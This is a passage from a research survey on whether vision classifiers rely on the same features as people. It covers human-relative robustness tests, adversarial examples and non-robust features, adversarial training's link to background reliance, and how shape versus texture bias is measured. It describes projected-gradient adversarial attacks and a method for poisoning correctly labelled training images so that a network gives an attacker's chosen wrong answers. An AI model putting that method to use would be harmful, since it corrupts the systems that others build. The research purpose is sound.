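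The sizes of the drops are more informative. Across the six changes in this comparison, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by 0.8 to 8 points on CIFAR-10. The model RLAT ranked first of seven on the benchmark's JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, with 99.1% accuracy. Within the range that people tolerate, its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.4%, and it ranked fifth. The benchmark didn't reveal this drop because most of its compressed images were only mildly degraded.

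The paper also calls two accurate models inconsistent, but neither example is convincing. One kept 99.7% of its answers under Gaussian noise, more than any of the other five models, and ranked fifth only because its own target was 99.8%. The other reportedly kept 93.7% of its answers under JPEG compression. But it was right on 99.4% of the original images and 96.6% of the compressed ones. With two possible answers, those error rates mean that at least 96% of its answers stayed the same.

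### Which proxies the requirement can catch

These requirements do not name any feature, so engineers can use them without knowing which proxy a model has learned. If a listed change destroys a feature but people can still recognise the object, the requirements rule out relying on that feature. For example, a car classifier that relied on the fine texture of paintwork would fail on blurred images.

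A model that relies on a proxy will pass if the proxy remains detectable in the altered images for as long as the object does. In the earlier two-number bird example, suppose lowering the contrast halves both the bird signal and the background signal. A model that uses only the background then gives half its former score with the same sign, so its answer stays the same. Testing it on ducks photographed on land would not expose this, because both requirements compare the model with its own performance on the original images. It would call the ducks landbirds before and after the change, so its accuracy would be low but unchanged.

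Swapping the background would reveal that this model relies on it, and would not change people's answers. But engineers would usually include swaps in the list of changes to test only if they already suspected this reliance. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, uses swaps against a known proxy.

Robustness to one kind of change can come with greater reliance on a proxy. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) examined models trained to withstand tiny worst-case pixel changes. On Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, another background test, breaking the link between object and background reduced these models' accuracy more than that of ordinary models. Frost and blur differ from these pixel changes, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it shows that robustness in general cannot be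 treated as a sign that a model uses the intended feature.

The human participants may have used proxies too. Someone who sees a badly blurred photograph for a fifth of a second may infer a car from the road around it. If so, the blur threshold of 0.98 requires the model to keep answering "car" when little but the road is recognisable, and the model may only be able to do that by using the surroundings.

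Many everyday changes are also missing from the list. Hu and colleagues left open how to handle shadows that cover part of an object and a pedestrian's change of clothes, which no simple formula describes. VIF does not apply to geometric changes such as rotation. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) measured human thresholds for such changes, but these are thresholds for noticing a difference, and people notice that a car is tilted long before they stop recognising it.

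Image generators can produce some of the missing changes. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language models and an image generator to alter photographs. People then judged whether the original label still applied, and it did for all but one of 300 altered ImageNet pictures. On street scenes, the method preserved pedestrians slightly less well than roads and vehicles, so a person would need to check that a pedestrian was still there before counting a missed one as a detector error.

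### From a threshold to a curve

A follow-up from the same group dropped the single threshold. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image corruption, with 16 categories to choose from instead of two. They plotted accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1, for people and for each model, and computed an index:

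index = 1 − (area by which the human curve exceeds the model's) / (area under the human curve).

An index of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average person at every level. The index compares the model directly with people instead of with its own baseline, and it removes the need to prove that accuracy did not drop. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under median blur, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy and had an index of 0.635. Further training on about 12,000 corrupted images raised the index to 0.828.

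The curves also showed that four kinds of noise affect people almost identically, as do five kinds of blur. Researchers can therefore measure human tolerance once for each group. They still have to test the models on every kind of noise and blur, because most models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

For object detection, *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits the requirement into locating an object and classifying it once located. Precision for the whole task is the product of the precisions for the two steps, so a detector that preserves both preserves the whole. But a detector can also preserve the whole while getting worse at one step. If precision falls from 0.8 to 0.7 in locating objects and rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in classifying them, the product stays at 0.56. In the experiments, which covered only frost and brightness, two detectors with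 the same overall score for finding people, 0.39, had different weaknesses. One scored 0.77 on the locating requirement and 0.84 on the classifying requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73.

Other researchers have questioned how well VIF measures what people can recognise. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) used people's answers on CIFAR-10 images from the 2022 experiment to test how well a VIF threshold predicts whether people will still give an altered image its original label. Across this dataset and an industrial one, combining 13 image measures improved accuracy by an average of 4.6% over VIF alone. Reaching 96% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images still required people to check almost half of them. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) also warns that better perceived quality does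 not always mean better recognition by machines.

The industrial images in the study by Ghobari and colleagues showed power-grid equipment with artificial snow, rain or fog. Two trained labellers could reject unrealistic pictures, but they could not tell whether a defect such as a cracked insulator had survived the alteration, so the company's experts had to review every image the labellers accepted. "What people can see" is a usable standard for cars because almost everyone recognises them, but for specialised images someone must first decide which people set the standard.

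### When models see better than people

A requirement based on human performance is useful only while people recognise images better than models do, and on some distortions they no longer do. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built six unusual distortions, including mosaics of other pictures and overlaid stickers, chosen so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They compared 58 vision models with 19 people, who viewed each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and were far more accurate on the other three.

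Li and colleagues found that the models' mistakes overlapped only partly with people's. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is complete overlap, the values ranged from 0 to 0.4. The researchers think that the models combine many cues, probably including background pixels. Such a model could exceed the human standard by using features that its developers wanted to exclude.

Comparing errors therefore reveals differences between people and networks that comparing accuracy misses. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) extends this comparison to which category people and networks mistake for which, using about 83,000 human trials on 12 kinds of distortion. A difference in errors is evidence that a network and a person use different features, but it does not identify those features.

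## Adversarial images: predictive features that people cannot see

Another way to test whether a network uses different features from people is to change an image so slightly that nobody notices and see whether the network's answer changes. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a network answer wrongly, and the altered image is an adversarial example.

The attacker first sets a limit ε on the size of the change. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. The attacker then calculates how each pixel affects the network's output, changes all the pixel values slightly to favour a wrong class, reduces the total change to fit the limit if it is too large, and repeats these steps. This procedure is called projected gradient descent.

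Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each step, engineers compute the most damaging perturbation δ for the current network and adjust the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels y:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max loss(x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A network's robust accuracy is its accuracy on test images under attack.

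### How invisible changes can add up

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple model of how such small changes can have such large effects. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Let its label y be +1 or −1, and suppose that each pixel value equals ηy plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1, where η = 2/√3072, or about 0.036.

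A single pixel value is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.4% of the time. Averaging all 3,072 values keeps the signal at 0.036 but reduces the noise to 1/√3072, or about 0.018. The signal is then about twice the noise, so the sign of the average matches the label 97.7% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every value by 2η, or 0.072, against the label, the average moves from ηy to −ηy, and its sign matches the label only 2.3% of the time. Each shift is about 7% of the noise in that pixel. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the average by only about 0.001.

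Suppose the image also contains one strong signal, equal to y in 95% of images and −y in the rest. A shift of 0.072 can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this signal is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The most accurate classifier combines the signal with the average and is right 99.2% of the time without the attack, but less than 10% of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their model, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 99% without an attack is right at most 19% of the time under attack. Adversarial training here keeps the classifier from relying on the average, but lowers its accuracy without an attack by about four points.

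### Training on images that look mislabelled

Real photographs also contain predictive signals that small changes can reverse, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With E for the average over images, a feature is useful if

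E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change:

E[min y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the worked example, an attack reduces the usefulness of the pixel average from 0.89 to −0.89, but reduces that of the strong signal only from 0.90 to 0.83.

To find out whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which they would be the only reliable guide to the right answer. They took each image in CIFAR-10, chose a new class for it, perturbed it until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. They chose the new class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another (every dog might become a "cat", for example). To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look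 wrong. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
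| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, even though its accuracy is lower. If every image that looks like a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible features will call real dogs cats and do worse than chance, so a network that gets real dogs right must have learned from the perturbations.

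The converse experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same internal activations as the training image in an adversarially trained network. They started from an unrelated image so that other features would carry no information about the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images was considerably robust. When the researchers used an ordinary network's activations to build the images instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

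A reviewer who checks every photograph and label could therefore approve a training set that teaches the wrong rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that this follows by symmetry from the fixed-rule result. An attacker could leave all the labels correct, change the images invisibly, and produce a network that gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer on 43.7% of ordinary test images, such as "bird" for a cat or "deer" for a dog.

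### Replies to the experiment

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond to Ilyas and colleagues, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect, so the remaining disagreement was about how to interpret it.

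One possible flaw is that the perturbations contain faint traces of features that people do use. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only features that were provably robust. With random new classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so part of the 63.3% probably came from such traces. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, so these traces don't explain the original result with that rule.

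Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without the perturbations. He trained a network briefly, kept only the CIFAR-10 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A second network, trained on these unaltered images, reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that the second network learns the first network's features. If the first network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, the second can learn that green suggests frogs. People can see the green, but the labels in the original experiment followed changes that they could not see. Wallace's result therefore does not rule out predictive features that people cannot see.

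Nakkiran objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful feature. He computed perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task, kept giving the right answer. Ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer 52.1% of the time, while his did so 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, because it had learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels.

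He also showed that a network can be fragile even when a simple rule would be robust. Each of his images was entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. With pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule can separate black from white even if every pixel changes by 0.9. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after pixel changes of 0.01.

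In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such "bugs" exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also alter features that help to classify ordinary images. This narrower claim fits all the experiments. It is less clear how strongly a network prefers the hidden features. The group reported that networks trained under the fixed rule followed the perturbations more than the visible objects. Nakkiran's replication found this with ℓ2 perturbations (33.2% against 27.3%) but the opposite with ℓ∞ (23.7% against 40.4%).

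The definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its useful part is perfectly robust. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment excludes such mixtures, because the attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn the wrong labels. They agreed that the definition needed improvement. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, a distinction that came out of this exchange.

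### Real patterns or artefacts

A feature can predict labels without describing the objects in the photographs. Philosophers of science distinguish artefacts from both real patterns and random noise. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and what it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A listener can use the drop to estimate the train's speed, but would be wrong to think that the horn had changed. Non-robust features might be artefacts of the way networks process images. They might instead be real patterns that human eyes miss, just as many animals see colour differences in a bird's plumage that most people cannot.

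Whether a developer should allow a model to use these features depends partly on whether they are real differences between classes or artefacts. A real difference could be a legitimate basis for a decision even if people cannot see it, and banning it would reduce accuracy. An artefact may still be useful, but only someone who understands where it comes from can predict when it will stop working.

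Comparing learning methods can show whether they find the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images and found that the original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images. This suggests that the features are not specific to one design, although all five networks learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extended the comparison to self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without class labels, and argued that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness there. That is evidence against treating them as general properties of the objects, although a real pattern can be useful for only some kinds of learning.

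In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so changing some features disturbs others. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes a similar connection. If this explanation is right, some adversarial examples come from the way a network stores ordinary features, which would make them closer to artefacts. It would still have to account for a second network learning real classes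 from the perturbations.

Useful non-robust features also occur outside photographs of animals and vehicles, as the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) indicates. They can cause errors even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones, and concludes that non-robust features misled the ordinary networks.

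### Pixel distance as a specification

Adversarial training contains a specification that is easy to overlook. By keeping the label y for every perturbed image, it requires that

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, two images within a distance ε of each other mean the same thing. Tsipras and colleagues describe the set of allowed perturbations as the invariances that a good model should satisfy, and say that the right set depends on the task.

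This specification is attractive when the shortcuts are unknown because it applies to every feature that a change of size ε can reverse, including ones nobody has noticed. In the worked example, it steers training away from the average of the pixels without anyone knowing that the average predicts the label. But it uses a numerical distance in place of human judgement. An engineer can choose ε without asking anyone, whereas the thresholds for blur and frost came from asking people what they could still recognise.

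Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* how poorly pixel distance matches meaning. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, left the goldfinch plainly recognisable. If a network must give the same answer after any change up to that size, the noise cannot alter its answer, but it must also keep answering "goldfinch" when the picture shows a pineapple. A smaller limit avoids this but lets the noise change the network's answer.

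A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Suppose two images of the same class were always closer under this distance than two images of different classes. Given one labelled example per class, a program could then classify every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

The researchers tested the consequences on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. One of them edited 50 digits by hand to look like different digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such changes are visible, but robust models of the time were supposed to handle them. Forty people then judged the edited digits, mixed with others. For 88% of the hand-edited images, at least 70% of the judges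 agreed on a new digit.

The researchers gave the same images to a network with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make its answer wrong. The network agreed with the judges on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, about what guessing would achieve. On 100 digits that a program had altered within the same limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the judges' label 63%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the right answer never changes within the limit.

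Ordinary training did better on this test. When the program altered digits within a limit of 0.3, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of those that people read as a different digit, while an adversarially trained network agreed on none. These percentages are rough because the program altered only 100 digits and most still looked like the original. But every robust model did worse than the ordinary one, and even training with a limit below 0.1 increased the number of these errors. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

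A network can satisfy an overly strict robustness requirement and still do well on the standard test because MNIST contains proxies that are themselves robust. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. This count withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST, where all the digits are centred and cleaned up, but it would be a poor guide to 8s in general.

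### Robust models and backgrounds

In photographs, the background can be a robust proxy of this kind. A lake fills thousands of pixels, and a slight change to each of them does not turn it into a forest. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds*, measured how much different networks depended on objects and on their surroundings. They collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and paid people to outline the objects. They then added random noise to either the object or the background and compared the network's accuracy in the two cases, a_fg and a_bg. With ā as the average of the two accuracies, they defined

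relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × the smaller of ā and 1 − ā).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means the network depends more on the object. For example, if accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the value is 0.2 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.5. The division lets us compare networks that differ in how well they tolerate noise overall.

Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any group tested, much lower than ordinary ResNets. This surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability. All the networks were more than 90% accurate on the clean photographs, so poor performance on the task doesn't explain the difference. Tsipras and colleagues had found that people can more easily make sense of the patterns formed by the pixels that most affect a robust network's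 error, and robust networks may also agree better with human importance maps. This is compatible with the low values because a feature can make sense to people and still be the wrong one to use, such as a lake used to identify a bird as a duck.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* offers an explanation, which the earlier two-number bird example can illustrate. The background signal b was always twice the bird signal s, so every rule with w_s + 2w_b = 1 fitted the training images. An attacker who can change each number by up to ε can lower a waterbird's score by up to ε × (|w_s| + |w_b|). That is ε for the bird-only rule, 0.6ε for the rule that ordinary training finds, and 0.5ε for the background-only rule. Adversarial training therefore produces the background-only rule, because the larger signal takes a larger change to overturn. That rule is further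 from the intended feature than the one ordinary training finds.

Under an ℓ2 limit, using two features can help even when both are equally strong. The attacker must divide a fixed total change between them, so a rule that splits its weight equally between s and b loses only 0.71ε, while a rule that uses one of them loses ε. In the paper's linear model, this is enough to make adversarial training use proxies that the best ordinary rule would ignore. Under an ℓ∞ limit, where the attacker can change every number by the full amount, adversarial training uses such a proxy only if it is the larger signal.

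The researchers' background tests on 20 adversarially trained ResNets broadly fit this account. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy on ImageNet-9 than ordinary networks did. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its ordinary counterpart lost 9.7%. Adversarially trained networks also did disproportionately badly on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, but not on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures, in which objects keep their usual backgrounds.

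A proxy can even improve a robustness score. The same researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that correlated with certain classes. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. A developer who looked only at robust accuracy would have preferred the networks trained with the strongest proxy.

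The networks in these experiments are now several years old, but ordinary training still has not removed the reliance on backgrounds. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted the objects at different sizes onto their own backgrounds or random ones. They tested a vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet, which had first been trained on captioned pictures and was 81.9% accurate on normal photographs. When the object was centred and covered a quarter of the picture, accuracy was 71.3% on the object's own background and 46.4% on a random one. When the object covered a sixteenth of the picture, accuracy was 44.8% and 7.2%. They cite the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, but did not retest it on newer designs.

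## Shape and texture on ImageNet: defining the feature people are said to use

Even without a background, a network can recognise a cat by the outline of its ears and body or by a patch of fur. The best-known view is that a model should use shape rather than texture, because people do. This view comes largely from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs (convolutional neural networks), such as ResNet-50, apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

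### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers needed images in which shape and texture indicated different categories. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no such surface, so they used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly.

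They combined the two sets by style transfer, which generates an image with the layout of one picture and the surface appearance of another. One result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They generated images for 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. The two categories were the same in 80 of these images and conflicted in the other 1,200.

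Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that "There is no right or wrong answer". Each person and each network received a score called shape bias:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count.

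People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues asked them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, so the preference seems hard to suppress.

This result describes how people classify images that have no correct label. It tells us which features a network should use only if networks should weigh shape and texture as people do. The researchers supported that assumption by changing how much a network relied on each cue and looking for benefits.

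### Training on stylised images

To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the original label. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, mostly preserves outlines, but its textures are unrelated to the class.

They checked this with BagNets, networks that use small squares of an image but not the relations between distant parts. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When trained and tested on stylised images, the same kind of BagNet scored 10.0%, while an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

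A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It had the same design as the original network, so the original's low shape bias must have come from its training data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7%. An object detector built on that last network also improved, from 70.7 to 75.1 on a 100-point scale.

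Texture was whatever the style-transfer program repainted, and shape was part of what it left in place, so nobody had to write down what a cat's shape is. The program also kept the general layout of the scene, so a network could presumably still use a painted lake to recognise a painted duck.

### Problems with the measurement

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network recognises shapes or textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% with one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 0.8. The score can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising textures but no better at recognising shapes.

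The score also depends on which classes the test allows as answers. ImageNet networks classify images into 1,000 classes, but the test considers only a preselected few. When all classes were allowed, the ImageNet-trained CNNs that Kim and colleagues examined predicted the shape's class for 4% of images on average and the texture's class for 21%, a shape bias of 0.16. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 0.40.

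Shape bias can even rise without any change to the network. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images before giving them to a large version of CLIP, and its shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur increased. They were following up a report that Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, had a shape bias of 0.99. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, and Wolff and colleagues found that this alone could account for the high score. Earlier researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made Imagen more like people. The training objective may still matter in other models. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that shape bias rose to nearly 0.7 as training gave more weight to modelling the images and less to classifying them.

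There are also doubts about the human score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in a sample of the images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Someone who cannot identify an image's texture has to answer with its shape, whatever they would otherwise prefer. People in the original study had recognised nearly all the texture pictures when these were shown alone, so the blending probably made the textures hard to identify.

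The short viewing time may have contributed. Wolff and colleagues note that people see mostly coarse detail at such brief exposures, and that the blur that made their model's errors most like people's roughly matches this loss of fine detail.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN that adds up evidence from every position will therefore find more evidence for the texture. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became less noticeable. In the original study, CNNs also preferred texture less strongly when it filled only the object's silhouette. People saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose the shape, so people and networks do differ, but part of the difference may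 be in how they treat a background rather than how they recognise an object.

### Three definitions

Some of this disagreement is about what "shape" and "texture" mean. Geirhos and colleagues define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, and texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. But they made their images with a style-transfer network, which uses different definitions. Its "content" is certain activations that preserve a picture's layout, and its "style" is a record of which activations tend to occur together, regardless of where.

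Kim and colleagues tested whether content is a good stand-in for shape. Across categories, networks' accuracy on the content cue correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes. The content cue therefore seems to carry local edges better than the overall outline. Accuracy on the style cue also correlated with the shape measures, which would not happen if style and shape were properly separate.

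Both of the later groups began with definitions of their own and built tests to match.

| Source | Shape | Texture | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Contours that describe 3D form; in practice, a style-transfer network's content features | A region with uniform statistics; in practice, the same network's style statistics | Combine the shape of one class with the texture of another |
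| Burgert and colleagues | Spatial arrangement and contours, both of the whole object and of its parts | Repetitive patterns and fine surface detail | Suppress one property and measure the loss of accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Geometric structure that does not repeat, both overall and local | A pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes | Isolate each cue and see how highly the model ranks the right class |

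Whether the keys of a computer keyboard, one of the 16 categories, count as shape or texture depends on the definition. The keys repeat, so they would be texture under Kim and colleagues' definition. Each key also has a contour and a place in the layout, so the keys could be either under Burgert and colleagues' definitions. A developer who tells a network to use shape therefore hasn't specified whether it may recognise a keyboard by its keys.

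### Measuring each cue separately

REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues' test, uses 6,000 images from 20 categories. People recognise ten of the categories mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and the other ten mainly by texture, such as "brain coral". Human agreement was 0.98 on the shapes and 0.80 on the textures. For each image, a network ranks all its classes by likelihood, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so a correct class in second place scores 1/2. The network's shape sensitivity is its average score over the shape cues, and its texture sensitivity is its average score over the texture cues.

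With these two numbers, the 8% model and the 80% model no longer look alike. Some earlier conclusions also change. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images but 0.49 on the new ones, which is no preference. Adversarial training, which earlier experiments linked to greater reliance on backgrounds, raised shape preference on the cue-conflict images more than methods designed to do so, but it had no significant effect on the new images.

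Kim and colleagues expected certain results from each training method, and they take the match with their actual results as evidence that their test is correct. This match is weak evidence if the expectations are wrong. The test also measures how well a network can use an isolated cue in a category that suits that cue. It does not show which cue the network uses for an ordinary photograph of a cat, where both shape and texture are present.

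### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 50 ordinary photographs from each of the 16 categories and removed one property from each photograph. They disrupted global shape by cutting the image into a grid of nine pieces and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with 36 pieces. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

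| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed, and the researchers conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Longer training with more varied alterations of the images removed much of this reliance. CLIP's results were close to people's in every column.

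These results are compatible with the cue-conflict results because removing a cue is different from reversing it. Let s be the evidence from shape and t the evidence from texture, each +1 for "cat" and −1 for "elephant", and suppose a network answers "cat" when 0.4s + 0.6t is positive and "elephant" when it is negative. An ordinary cat scores 1. Removing its texture (t = 0) lowers the score to 0.4, which is still "cat". Giving it elephant skin (t = −1) lowers the score to −0.2, which is "elephant". This network follows texture in every conflict, but it doesn't need texture to classify an ordinary photograph.

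The name "local shape" is also debatable. Shuffling 36 pieces destroys the overall outline too. In a 224-pixel image, each piece is only about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling also cuts up any texture with a coarser pattern. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no operation isolates a feature perfectly. They add that shuffling creates artificial block edges, and that some modern training methods resemble the suppression operations. A network trained on images with squares missing may tolerate these operations because it saw similarly disrupted images in training.

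Another difficulty is that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. A larger loss of accuracy would then reflect a stronger intervention and not a greater reliance on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both interventions on one scale. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated J, the distance between the categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

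SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

If an alteration reduces J from 2 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. The later study replaced shuffling with a distortion that bends the picture without cutting it, used Gaussian blur to suppress texture, and compared the two at settings that did similar damage. All five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under the distortion, so texture came out as the more important cue, reversing the earlier study's conclusion.

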